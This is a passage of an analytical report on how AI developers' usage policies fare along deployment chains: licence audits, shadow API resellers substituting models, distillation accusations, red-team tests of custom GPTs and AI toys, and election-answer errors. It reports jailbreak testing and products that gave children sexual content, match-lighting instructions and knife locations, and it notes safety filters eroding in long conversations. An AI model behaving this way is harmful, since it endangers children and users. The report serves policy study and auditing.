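|---|---|---|---|
| The audited firm doesn't choose or pay the auditor | Duflo and colleagues | Strong for the whole package of reforms, weak for payment alone | Not tested, and the rule was a government's |
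| Breaking the rule can cost the firm business | Amengual and Distelhorst | Fairly strong near the pass mark | Not tested |
| The firm gets practical help | Distelhorst and colleagues | Moderate for wages and hours, none for safety | Not tested |
| The firm has the capacity to comply | Boudreau | Suggestive, from a comparison within 84 factories | Some lower-tier suppliers took part, without separate results |

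The gap in the last column is hard to fill. A buyer can usually reach the next factory in the chain only through its direct supplier, unless many buyers act together, as they did in the Alliance. Researchers also have trouble reaching these factories, because they can't include a hidden workshop in a randomized experiment until somebody finds it.

A router is like a first-tier supplier to an AI developer, and the developer could fairly easily meet the first two conditions with routers. It could choose and pay whoever reviews a router's controls, then send its own test requests to check the reviewer's work. It could also withdraw approval from routers that keep failing. If OpenAI never withdrew approval, its approval rule might have as little effect as Gap's failing grade did before 2016. A small integrator with nobody to review flagged accounts is more like the poorly managed factories in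 Bangladesh, where enforcement achieved little.

A developer could also test this more cheaply than Gap or the Alliance could. It has enough integrators to pick half by lottery and warn them that they would lose access after a second failed check. It could offer all integrators the same technical help and send identical test requests through every product. Including integrators that buy through a router would show whether the warning works one tier further down.

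## Measurements of resold AI access and redistributed AI models

Researchers who study factories usually need a brand's permission to see its audits or orders. Parts of the AI deployment chain are easier to observe from outside. Open-weight models and much of the code that uses them are in public repositories, and anyone can buy access from a reseller and test what it delivers.

### What happens to a model's licence

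Hugging Face is the largest public library of AI models, and GitHub is the largest for code. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, followed licences from one site to the other. They collected the licence labels of about 1.6 million models in April 2025, but traced only the 9,112 models with more than 20 "likes" from users. They searched GitHub for Python files containing each model's name and checked that the code loaded the model rather than just mentioning it in a comment. They found 136,375 repositories using 6,999 of the models. They then ran licence-detection software on each repository's licence and notice files and grouped the results.

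| Model's licence group | What it mainly requires | Links where the repository's licence was in the same group |
|---|---|---|
| Permissive | Credit to the author | 91.9% |
| Copyleft | Derived works must carry the same or a compatible licence | 25.3% |
| Non-commercial | No commercial use | 6.7% |
| Share-alike | Modified versions must carry the same or a compatible licence | 1.7% |
| Machine-learning | Often bans named uses | 0.4% |

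Machine-learning licences, the group that includes behavioural-use licences, almost disappear between models and repositories. Jewitt and colleagues found a licence conflict in 128,568 of 362,424 links between a model and a repository, or 35.5%. In nearly all of these conflicts, the model had a restrictive licence and the repository had a permissive one. In 84.9% of the conflicts, the model had a machine-learning licence and the repository had a permissive one.

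Without that one pattern, only about 5% of links have conflicts, so the headline figure depends on whether the pattern breaks the licence. Often it may not, because, as Jewitt and colleagues note, machine-learning licences commonly let an application's own code carry a different licence as long as the application includes the model's original terms. For example, a repository can put its code under the permissive MIT licence, keep a copy of the model's licence in another file and comply with both.

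Few repositories seem to have done this. Of the 513,561 licences the software detected in the repositories, only 995 were machine-learning licences. By comparison, a permissive licence replaced a machine-learning licence in more than 109,000 links.

But many of the repositories may not have needed a copy. A script that loads a model by its Hugging Face name does not contain the weights; anyone who runs it downloads them from Hugging Face, where the developer has posted the licence. A clause that applies to people who redistribute a model may not cover someone whose code only refers to it by name. Jewitt and colleagues also found that 81.5% of repositories using proprietary hosted models had permissive licences. A licence for an application's code cannot change OpenAI's terms, for example, so a permissive one does not show that OpenAI's usage policy has stopped applying to the application.

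The compatibility rules behind the European Commission's licensing tool flag only 3.2% of the same links, mainly because they were written for ordinary software and don't cover use restrictions. Their much lower estimate is therefore no more reliable than the higher one.

The study measures only whether developers pass on the written terms, not whether anyone uses a model in a forbidden way. Someone who builds a recipe app on Llama and wrongly leaves out Meta's licence has failed to pass on the ban on malware but hasn't written malware, while a malware author could keep the licence file intact. The study also doesn't measure what happens when somebody modifies a model and uploads the new version, which is where a flow-down clause most clearly applies.

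### Losing terms that restrict nobody

A later audit suggests that carelessness is a better explanation for why developers drop use restrictions than objection to them. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) examined models and datasets under three permissive licences, MIT, Apache-2.0 and BSD-3-Clause. These licences don't forbid any particular use, but they require anyone who redistributes the work to keep the licence text and the copyright notice.

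Of 4,077 models with such a label, 95.8% lacked the full licence text. Only 3.2% had both the text and a copyright notice, compared with 74.2% of the applications on GitHub. Among 462 models and datasets from 15 of the most-followed organisations on Hugging Face, seven (1.5%) had both.

The two sites probably differ because GitHub projects conventionally have a separate licence file, while on Hugging Face the licence is mainly a label on the model's description page. When a model's developer omits the licence text, the applications built on the model also have no supplied copy to pass on. The audit found 907 applications that use all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a popular language model that has an Apache label but no licence text.

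Even when the developer had fully documented a model, applications usually dropped its copyright notice, keeping it in only 121 of 2,104 model-to-application links (5.75%). Some of these applications presumably also load the model by name and contain no copy of it. The sample is also unusual because it includes only models whose training data the researchers could trace, and just 7.1% of models on Hugging Face list any training data.

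Copying a notice takes almost no effort and restricts nobody, so developers who leave it out seem to do so out of habit. A garment supplier that subcontracts in secret, by contrast, often saves money or keeps an order it would otherwise lose. Many of the licence conflicts in the 2025 study also look avoidable, since the application's developer could have resolved 86.4% of them by choosing a different licence. If habit is the main cause, Hugging Face could fix much of the problem by attaching the full licence to every download. The next developer would then receive the rule in writing, though this wouldn't make anyone obey it.

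### Use restrictions that nobody tracks

Most models on Hugging Face have no licence to pass on. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025), in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence*, analysed 1.7 million models there and found licences on almost 650,000. Of the licensed models, 12.1% had a behavioural-use licence and 61.5% an open-source one. At about the same time, Jewitt and colleagues (2025) classed 19% of model licences as machine-learning licences, a broader category than behavioural-use licences.

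McDuff and colleagues describe these licences as increasingly popular. The number of models that use them has grown, but their share may not have. An earlier study they cite found that the share rose from almost nothing to over 20% in the 18 months from mid-2022. McDuff and colleagues' own figure is lower, although the two studies may have counted differently.

The restrictions are fairly consistent across licences. For example, the licences for BLOOM (the BigScience model), Llama and Google's Gemma all prohibit harassment in slightly different words. McDuff and colleagues also ran a public website that people used to generate 308 custom licences in 14 months. Clauses against deception, illegal activity and malware were among the most popular.

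McDuff and colleagues conclude that tools for tracking whether people obey these clauses are "severely lacking". A code scanner can detect that a program loads Llama, but not that the program's owner uses it to harass someone. Watermarks could help trace output back to a model, but somebody would still have to recognise the violation and act on it. Large companies might manage this, but a university group that releases a model usually has no staff for it.

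Factory auditors, for all their faults, do at least visit. Nobody routinely visits the users of an open-weight model.

McDuff and colleagues expect some developers to respond by deliberately weakening their models in certain areas, so that compliance depends less on the user.

### A limit built into the weights

The Chinese developer Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, in October 2026. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data so that the release would not extend what freely available models can do. Moonshot then tested several models on exploiting real software flaws.

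| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous version | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro with the cyberattack material left in | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |

Removing the material raised the share of tasks the model failed from 9.5% to 19%. This is better evidence than any licence audit provides, because it compares versions of the same model with and without the material and measures what they can do rather than what their documents prohibit. Everyone who downloads the model also gets this limit on its abilities, whether or not they read the licence.

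But the limit is small compared with the model's overall progress. The released version still solved more than twice as many tasks as its predecessor, presumably because exploiting software depends heavily on general programming skill, which Moonshot had good reason to improve. Someone who wants the missing ability can download DeepSeek's model, which scored higher. One developer's restraint therefore has little effect unless other developers show the same restraint. The Bangladesh Accord solved a similar problem by binding many brands at once.

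Removing knowledge from a model may have a longer-lasting effect than training it to refuse, because refusal training leaves the ability in place. Restoring a missing ability requires training the model on suitable data, which takes computing power. Moonshot's scores don't show how much data or computing power is needed to recover the lost 9.5 percentage points.

The previous model, Kimi K3, shows the weakness of relying on safeguards or licence terms. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits in official tests, TechInformed reports. Its licence requires some businesses that sell access to the model to sign a separate agreement, and larger products to display Moonshot's branding, but neither condition applies to internal use. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has warned that the cyber abilities of open models create a "persistent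 and irreversible" risk of misuse, according to The Decoder.

### Access where developers do not sell it

OpenAI's API is not directly available in China, Russia or Iran, but resellers serve customers there anyway.

In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) call such services "shadow APIs". They define a shadow API as a service that sells access to well-known models through its own accounts, serves regions that the developers exclude and does not disclose where it sends requests. OpenRouter does not meet this definition because it discloses its routing.

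To find these services, the researchers searched the code published with papers at two AI conferences in 2024. Of 92 projects that used a language model through an API, 21 (23%) called at least one shadow service. The researchers then searched other repositories for the same services, found more services there, and repeated the search until they found nothing new. They identified 17 services and 187 papers that used them, 116 of which had appeared in peer-reviewed journals or conferences. Most of these papers' authors worked at institutions in places with restricted access, such as China.

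The 23% is a rare measurement of breaches of AI access rules against a known total. It resembles the finding that suppliers sent 36% of one sourcing company's orders to unauthorised factories. But the AI figure covers only researchers who published their code, and they may break the rules more or less often than other users. Academics have less money than companies, which makes a discount more attractive. However, the search counted only those who left the service's address in their code, so it would miss more careful users.

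Lawfare lists professors, students, technology workers, developers and hobbyists among the people who pay for resold access in China, along with smaller resellers who repackage it. Most customers are not criminals, and many probably want nothing that the rest of the usage policy forbids. Zhang and colleagues do not treat using such a service as misconduct in itself, because official access can be unavailable or too expensive.

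Rules are hard to enforce against these sellers. Individuals without a transparent identity ran 15 of the 17 services, and only one service had a valid company registration. Four services had shut down by the time the researchers finished writing. OpenAI later began requiring intermediaries to get approval, which gives it clear grounds to cut off such a seller, but a seller nobody can identify could presumably reopen under another name.

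### Whether the buyer gets the advertised model

A hosted model's built-in safeguards survive resale, but the buyer gets them only if the reseller supplies the model it advertises.

Zhang and colleagues tested this between September and December 2025. They bought access to the same eight models, including versions of GPT-5, Gemini and DeepSeek, from each of three popular services, labelled A, E and H. They asked the 24 resold versions and the official versions the same mathematics and science questions, and tested a smaller group of models on medicine and law.

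They also tried to identify the model behind each service by fingerprinting, which involves sending it carefully chosen questions and comparing the answers with those of known models. In a trial where the researchers knew the right answer, fingerprinting was correct 96% of the time and wrongly flagged an honest service in 3% of cases. At that rate, 24 tests would produce fewer than one false alarm on average.

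| Service | Average accuracy lost, mathematics and science | Average accuracy lost, medicine and law | Failed fingerprint tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9.81 points | 16.96 points | 5 of 8 |
| E | 2.64 points | 15.71 points | 2 of 8 |
| H | 6.46 points | 14.75 points | 4 of 8 |

Of the 24 resold models, 11 (45.83%) failed the fingerprint test. Four of the 11 matched a larger or newer model from the same developer, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini, so a failure did not always mean that the buyer got something worse. Another four matched a small open-weight model from a different company, and the remaining three matched a different version of DeepSeek's model.

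The least believable cases of apparent fraud are the two in which a service claimed to sell GPT-5 but the fingerprint matched GLM-4-9B, a small Chinese model. The supposed GPT-5 scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the real one on a competition-level mathematics test, on which another small model, Qwen2.5-7B, scored 3.33%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a substitute can resemble the original on standard tests, but it seems more likely that the fingerprint was wrong or that the service switched models between tests.

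The largest performance gap also occurred without an apparent substitution. On questions from a US medical licensing exam, the official Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82% correctly and the resold versions about 37%, a gap of up to 47.21 percentage points. The fingerprint matched Gemini 2.5 Flash at all three services. That model accounts for most of the average loss in medicine and law. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers had turned off or reduced the model's reasoning step to save money. The three services gave almost identical results, so they may have shared a supplier or a default setting.

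Price was no guide to quality. Service A, for example, charged the official rate for the GPT-5 that failed its fingerprint test.

The researchers tested whether the resold models refused harmful requests as often as the official ones, which is the important question for usage policies. They sent three models harmful requests disguised with four kinds of jailbreak (a prompt designed to get round a model's refusals). Another AI model then scored each answer, with higher scores for more harmful answers.

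Resold models scored higher than the official ones in some tests and lower in others. With one jailbreak, GPT-5-mini scored 0.04 through service A and 0.02 through the official service, both very low. The largest difference was on a test where the official Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 and the resold versions scored about 0.67.

The resold versions of Gemini also did badly on medical questions, so their safety result may reflect poorer answers in general rather than resellers enforcing Google's rules better than Google did. The score depends on both a model's willingness to help with harmful requests and its ability to do so, and a drop in either can look like better safety.

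If a reseller substitutes another company's model, the original developer's policy has no practical effect on the request. When a buyer asks for GPT-5 and gets GLM-4, OpenAI never sees the request and none of its built-in safeguards apply. Zhang and colleagues report results for three services over a few months and don't extend them to the other 14.

### Copying models through resold access

Distillation means training one model on the answers of another, usually a stronger one. The technique is standard and not illegal in itself, but Anthropic forbids customers to use it to build competing models without permission, and OpenAI restricts it with some exceptions. The original developer's rules don't apply to people who use the new model. TechRadar's *Chinese military reportedly uses American AI models to train its defense systems* described one possible consequence in August 2026.

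The best-documented cases of training on another company's model outputs are those the researchers reported themselves. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents. In a November 2024 paper, a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and using them to train a model made by Alibaba. Alibaba researchers reported in 2025 using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material for smaller versions of their Qwen models. Neither the university nor Alibaba responded to Reuters.

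People rarely publish accounts of things they expect to be punished for, so these papers suggest that the researchers saw little risk in what they described. The papers aren't evidence about resellers, however, because the researchers could have obtained the answers without using one.

Anthropic is the main source of measurements of resold access. In February 2026 it accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of copying Claude through services that resell access, Fortune (2026) reported. According to CyberScoop, Anthropic counted about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed 13 million exchanges with Claude to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000, less than 1% of the total, to DeepSeek, the best-known of the three.

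In June Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen lab had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June, according to *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026). The alleged total is thousands of times the number of answers in the Shanghai paper, but it averages only about 1,160 exchanges per account. A busy programmer could reach that number in the same period, so no single account need have looked unusual.

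These figures come from Anthropic's own records, which outsiders can't check. Anthropic also has an interest in the matter and combined its February accusations with a renewed call for stricter export controls. But the accusations are specific enough that the accused firms could contest them in detail.

CyberScoop could not immediately reach the three firms accused in February. Alibaba had not responded to the June accusation when the Chinese state newspaper Global Times published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). The article quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called distillation a widely used technique and attributed the accusations to anxiety about losing technological dominance. His argument is a fair defence of distillation in general, but it doesn't address the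 fake accounts.

Chinese officials took a similar position in talks with the US Commerce Department in Chengdu in July. A US official told Reuters that they defended distillation as standard practice and said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no concrete commitments. The Chinese government documents that Reuters reviewed encourage distillation as a way to spread AI through industry, but contain no instructions to copy American models.

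The two sides also disagree about how much the copying matters. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers large-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The disagreement can't be resolved by counting exchanges, because the count doesn't measure how much each answer improved the new model.

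Closing the accounts stops further copying but does not recover the answers already collected. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation is attractive because a team can keep the answer to one expensive query and train on it again. Anthropic's monitoring may therefore identify a copying campaign but be too slow to prevent most of the benefit. Anthropic (2026) reports that one of the notable misuse cases it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 involved distillation of a model in its Fable or Mythos class, which includes its strongest models.

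In September 2026 Anthropic also accused Moonshot and DeepSeek of secretly sending their customers' prompts to Claude and presenting the replies as their own models' work, exposing sensitive military and government data, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data*. If this is true, those customers were using Claude without knowing it and had no reason to read Anthropic's usage policy.

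## Tests of products built on AI models

Researchers and consumer groups have used apps and bought toys as ordinary customers would, then asked the products for things that the model developer's rules forbid. These tests show how a finished product responds to users, while licence files and resellers' accounts show only how the model is distributed.

### Custom GPTs in OpenAI's store

A custom GPT is a version of ChatGPT that a user has set up for a particular purpose by writing instructions and sometimes adding files or links to other services. The underlying model stays the same. OpenAI runs a store for these chatbots and reviews each one, partly by machine and partly by hand, before listing it. This is one of the shortest deployment chains, because OpenAI writes the rules, runs the model and hosts the product. A rule that fails here is unlikely to work better in a chain that adds a cloud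 platform and a router.

Rodriguez, Seymour and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer Chatbots*, checked custom GPTs against three of OpenAI's rules, which banned academic dishonesty, violations of other people's privacy, and GPTs dedicated to romantic companionship. They searched the GPT store for words such as "homework", "hacking" and "girlfriend", found 821 GPTs and completed the test on 782. OpenAI's GPT-4o model wrote five direct requests for each GPT, tailored to the GPT's description. One was for the steps to create a tool that monitors someone's online activity without their consent. GPT-4o then judged each answer against a more detailed version of the rule. A GPT failed if it gave even one forbidden answer.

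| Group of GPTs | Share that failed |
|---|---|
| Romantic | 98.0% |
| Academic | About two-thirds |
| Cybersecurity | 7.4% |
| All 782 | 58.7% |

The 58.7% depends on how many GPTs of each kind the search happened to return, so it isn't a failure rate for the whole store. The 98% is unsurprising, because a search for "girlfriend" will mostly find GPTs whose stated purpose breaks the rule. It is still a bad result for OpenAI's review, which had let those GPTs in. *GPT Store Mining and Analysis* (2024) had already reported that the same search word brought up the same kind of chatbot.

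A GPT fails if it gives a forbidden answer to any of the five test requests, so one that does so for one request in ten would fail 41% of the time. The judge's mistakes add up in the same way. GPT-4o, the judge, agreed with a human annotator on 39 of 40 answers, but a judge that wrongly flagged 2.5% of acceptable answers would fail about 12% of GPTs that never broke a rule. A smaller share of cybersecurity GPTs failed, so false alarms must have been rarer, at least in that group. *Beyond Single-Policy* (2026), a study of chatbots that have to follow several company policies at once, cautions that error estimates vary with the model family used as the judge.

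The test also left out requests disguised as stories or role-play. Rodriguez and colleagues had prepared some, but excluded them because three human annotators agreed barely more than chance would predict on which answers broke a rule. The researchers therefore regard their failure rates as a lower bound.

That is doubtful for the academic rule. An essay is dishonest only if a student hands it in as their own work, and the request usually doesn't show whether that will happen. One of the most widely used GPTs in the sample, advertised for searching and summarising documents, wrote a complete university-level essay on request. A teacher who wanted a model answer could have made the same request. The privacy rule has a similar problem. One cybersecurity GPT refused to help build a monitoring tool when the request mentioned a lack of consent, but helped when the request didn't mention consent.

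### How much comes from the base model

Rodriguez and colleagues then put the same requests to ordinary ChatGPT, without any customisation. They managed this for 688 of the 782 GPTs. The results with GPT-4 as the underlying model were:

| | ChatGPT passed | ChatGPT failed |
|---|---|---|
| Custom GPT passed | 292 | 14 |
| Custom GPT failed | 34 | 348 |

Of the custom GPTs, 55.5% failed, while ChatGPT failed on 52.6% of the sets of requests, so customisation added only about three percentage points. When a custom GPT failed, ChatGPT failed on the same requests 91% of the time. The results for GPT-4o were almost the same. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that most violations originate in the base model and that customisation tends to amplify them. The clearest exceptions were several romantic GPTs that posed as a partner or linked to outside services advertising similar chatbots, which ChatGPT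 did not do.

This comparison probably understates what the builders contributed to the romantic group. OpenAI's rule was against GPTs *dedicated* to romantic companionship. Somebody who publishes a GPT called "girlfriend" has chosen that purpose, so the GPT breaks the rule. ChatGPT can give identical answers to an affectionate request without breaking it, because it isn't dedicated to romantic companionship.

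The conclusion holds up better for essays and monitoring tools, and it changes the usual account, in which a rule weakens as it moves down the chain. OpenAI had written these rules but had not fully built them into the model, so a builder who wanted to comply would have had to add the missing refusals. The nearest equivalent in clothing would be a brand whose own factories don't meet its supplier code.

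The researchers emailed their evidence to OpenAI. Five days later, OpenAI expressed interest and pointed them to a public form that accepted one GPT at a time, which was impractical for reporting hundreds. Over the next two weeks, seven of the reported GPTs disappeared from the store.

Cost is a poor reason not to run such tests. Writing the requests and judging the answers cost $10.06 for all 782 GPTs, or just over a cent each, while Rodriguez and colleagues estimate that a five-minute human review costs about $1.25 in wages. The basic audit of Loblaw's supplier in Rana Plaza cost $1,200. However, the researchers had to automate the ChatGPT website, which OpenAI's terms forbid, so outsiders had no permitted way to check at this scale whether OpenAI was enforcing its rules. OpenAI has since replaced both base models several times, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest, but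 the method would work just as well on the newer models.

### FoloToy's teddy bear

A toy maker that puts a chatbot in a teddy bear is an integrator, one tier further from the developer's control than the maker of a custom GPT. *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025), a November report for the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, describes tests of four AI toys. One was Kumma, a $99 bear from the Singapore company FoloToy that ran on an OpenAI model.

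Kumma had very few safeguards. The National (2025) reported that it gave detailed instructions for lighting a match and discussed sexually explicit topics in conversations lasting more than ten minutes. Futurism's *Model Behavior* also reported that Kumma advised on where to find pills.

OpenAI suspended FoloToy that month for breaking its policies, as it confirmed in OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025). In Fox Business' *Watchdog group warns AI teddy bear discusses sexually explicit content, dangerous activities*, OpenAI said that it prohibits any use that exploits, endangers or sexualises people under 18, that this rule applies to every developer using its API, and that it monitors and enforces it. FoloToy temporarily stopped selling its AI toys and changed the bear after an internal safety audit.

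FoloToy had the rule in writing, but OpenAI enforced it only after a consumer group found the violation. OpenAI's monitoring evidently hadn't led to the bear's removal from the market, possibly because a filter receives the same text whether an adult types a question about sex or a child asks a toy one. FoloToy's instructions to the model may have mentioned a teddy bear, which would have given OpenAI a clue that children were using it, but those instructions aren't public.

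OpenAI says ChatGPT is not meant for children under 13, according to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*. But NBC News' *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens* points out that such age limits apply to people using the chatbots, and that companies building on the models often face no similar restriction. On that reading, FoloToy broke OpenAI's rules through what its talking bear discussed, not by selling the bear for small children.

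### How closely developers check their customers

A few months later PIRG examined how a toy maker gets access to a model by signing up as a developer with five companies. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked "no substantive vetting questions", Futurism reported, and wanted only basic details such as an email address and a credit card number. The fifth, Anthropic, asked how PIRG intended to use its models and, according to NBC News, whether it planned to build a product for minors.

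Asking the question did not prevent PIRG from building a simulated teddy bear for children on the developer platforms of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. The exercise shows that access is easy to get. Because the simulated bear never went on sale, it does not show how long these companies would tolerate a toy with real customers.

A suspension has less effect if opening a new account takes only an email address and a card, because the suspended company can return under another name or a competitor can make the same toy with the same faults. The bad publicity may well have hurt FoloToy more than losing its account did. OpenAI's approval rule of November 2026 does not change this, because it covers services that give others direct access to a model, not products such as toys.

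### The toys a year later

In January 2026 Common Sense Media, a non-profit that studies children and technology, judged more than a quarter of AI toys' responses unsuitable for children, according to *Child advocacy groups urge major retailers to stop AI toy sales* (Carley, 2026). *‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’* (Klein, 2026) reports that the group advised keeping the toys away from children under five.

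*AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (Daily Voice, 2026) describes PIRG's tests of seven toys for its November 2026 report. Two of them, GoLabs' AI Panda and Alilo's Smart AI Bunny, talked explicitly about sex and helped the researchers find hazardous items at home. The panda listed ten places in the house to look for knives. Both toys' safety filters became less reliable as conversations went on. The custom GPT study, which used five separate requests, was not designed to find this weakness.

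Kumma now cut off inappropriate conversations, even long ones. This is the best outcome in the toy case, but it is weak evidence that OpenAI's policy had taken effect. PIRG's result doesn't show whether the bear still ran on an OpenAI model, and FoloToy had its own reasons to avoid another scandal. If FoloToy had switched to another developer's model, OpenAI's suspension might have helped make the bear safer while ending OpenAI's authority over it.

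Alilo's bunny, which the company markets for children as young as three, failed PIRG's tests in December 2025. Alilo then told NBC News that it was conducting a "rigorous and detailed" review, but the bunny failed again in 2026.

More than 155 child safety groups and experts then asked Amazon and eBay to stop selling AI toys until independent tests showed them to be safe. They had found more than 50 such toys on Amazon's US site. Many listings promoted a toy for children as young as three but gave an age setting of 16 to 18. One plush bunny for ages three and up could connect to ChatGPT, according to the groups' letter.

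A rule could also take effect at the retailer, which can refuse to sell a toy, much as Walmart could refuse a shipment of shorts. Amazon replied that it requires third-party sellers to comply with applicable laws and regulations. OpenAI's usage policy is not a law or regulation, so a toy that breaks it can still meet Amazon's stated requirement. US senators had urged the Federal Trade Commission in March 2026 to use its powers against deceptive marketing of AI toys, in a letter published by the Office of Senator Duckworth (2026). Such action by the commission would give retailers a legal reason to act.

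### Seven chatbots before the midterms

With the toys, another company stood between the developer and the user. Even without such a company, a model may behave differently in the developer's own app than through its API, which makes a test run before the US midterm elections of November 2026 harder to interpret.

*New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) describes the test, which Dewey Digital carried out for the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good. By late October the firm had collected 151,872 answers from ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two AI features of Google Search. The questions concerned 63 close races and used the exact wording of popular Google searches, so they resembled voters' real questions more closely than PIRG's persistent questioning resembled the way a child talks.

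In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were outdated or factually wrong, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for instance into missing a deadline. About a third of Claude's answers were wrong or outdated, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. Assuming each chatbot gave the same number of answers, the other four averaged about 7%. In Spanish, 32% of responses to voting questions were refusals, errors or blanks, compared with 14% for the same questions in English.

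Claude's result may depend partly on whether the testers used Claude's own app or its API, since the two can differ. Gardner doesn't specify which they used.

A developer's own app combines the model with additions that can include hidden instructions, web search and notices that direct voters to an official source. An API customer may get the model with few or none of these and has to supply the rest. Without a search tool, a model will confidently give last year's deadline. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes work to make Claude's election answers accurate and impartial before the midterms, but such safeguards protect only people who use Claude through a product that includes them.

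If the testers used the API and missing safeguards caused some of the errors, a company that builds a voter guide on Claude's API could reproduce those errors for all its users unless it added its own safeguards. If the testers used the app, its safeguards did not prevent the errors. Putting the same questions to the app and the API on the same day and publishing both error rates would show whether the app makes fewer errors.

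A separate test suggests that many such errors persist despite developers' precautions. For *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026), The Washington Post had six chatbots write more than 3,000 voter guides for addresses in every US county. OpenAI and Anthropic had both promoted partnerships to supply reliable election information, but ChatGPT listed a Missouri Senate race that did not exist, and Claude listed local politicians in Wyoming as candidates for federal office.

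None of these errors breaks a usage policy in the way that writing malware does, because the voter did nothing wrong. They matter here because results from testing a developer's app may not apply to products that other companies build on the same model, and results from testing the API may not apply to the app.

### Surprise visits compared with factory audits

A factory that knows when an auditor is coming can coach its workers and show falsified records. Alilo could not prepare its toy bunny in this way, because PIRG's researchers already had it. PIRG also chose the toys itself and did not depend on their makers for repeat business, which gives it much of the independence that the Gujarat experiment had to create by changing who paid the auditors.

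PIRG's tests have become easier to anticipate, however, because it has tested AI toys two Novembers in a row and published what it asks about. A toy maker can block questions about knives, matches and sex without making the toy safer on any other subject, like the factory that hung two hooks for one fire extinguisher. Kumma's improvement on these topics could be real but limited to them. A tester can reduce the problem by keeping some questions secret and changing them each year.

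Testers who are independent of the manufacturer can also have a stake in the results. PIRG campaigns for stricter rules on toys, and alarming results get it more attention. It also reported Kumma's improvement, which is some evidence that it reports fairly.

Seven toys is also a very small sample. Even if PIRG had picked them at random, two failures out of seven would be compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from about 4% to 71%. The midterm test had far more answers, but they came from only seven chatbots. Testers who look for suspicious products, as the custom GPT researchers did with their search words, will also find more violations than a random sample would contain. Their results can prove that a violation got through but can't measure how common violations are.

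Comparing these failure rates with the factory figures would not show whether AI rules fare better or worse. The custom GPT study failed a chatbot for one bad answer in five. By that standard, all 229 factories that the Fair Wear Foundation audited would have failed, since none fully met its health and safety requirements. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) used a more informative design. For each state, it put 15 ordinary questions about voting and five adversarial ones to chatbots from six developers, which helps distinguish a product that misleads ordinary voters from one that fails only when provoked.

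Factory auditors can go inside, ask for the payroll and interview workers, although payroll records are sometimes false and workers sometimes lie. Someone testing a chatbot from outside has much less to work with because they see only questions and answers. *Beyond Single-Policy* tested reconstructions of company chatbots, which leave out account data, many of the connected tools, and any hidden internal policies. Testers may not even know whose policy to apply, because they often have only the product's maker's word for which model it uses, and resellers have sold one model under another's name.

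The effect of a finding depends on the developer, just as an audit report has little effect unless the buyer acts on it. OpenAI suspended FoloToy after a report that made national news. When university researchers privately sent OpenAI evidence about hundreds of chatbots in its own store, it referred them to a form. Two cases can't show that publicity made the difference, and a toy bear that talks about sex to small children is more urgent than a chatbot that writes essays. But the store had urgent cases too, since some of the chatbots that disappeared after the researchers' email had offered sexual guidance for teenagers.

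## Case reports of AI developers enforcing rules on customers

A consumer group can show that a product breaks a developer's rules, but only a company that supplies the model can cut off the customer's access. Anthropic and OpenAI publish some figures on how often they enforce their rules. There are also enough documents from two disputes over military customers, one involving Anthropic and the other Microsoft, to trace who knew what and who could act on it.

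### Banned accounts and police referrals

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). Earlier half-year totals were much lower. Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) lists 1.1 million for the second half of 2024. *System Trust and Reporting* lists 690,000 for the first half of 2025 (August 2025 edition) and 1.45 million for the second half of 2025 (January 2026 edition).

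Anthropic does not explain why the total rose nearly eightfold in six months. Perhaps more people broke the rules, Anthropic caught more of them, or a few operators opened accounts in bulk. Anthropic may also have changed what it counts. In August 2025 it described the total as bans for breaking its usage policy, but by January 2026 the description also covered its terms of service and its rules on supported regions. Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals* lists opening an account from an unsupported location as a reason for a ban, so the total can include people banned for their location as well as people banned for misuse such as writing malware.

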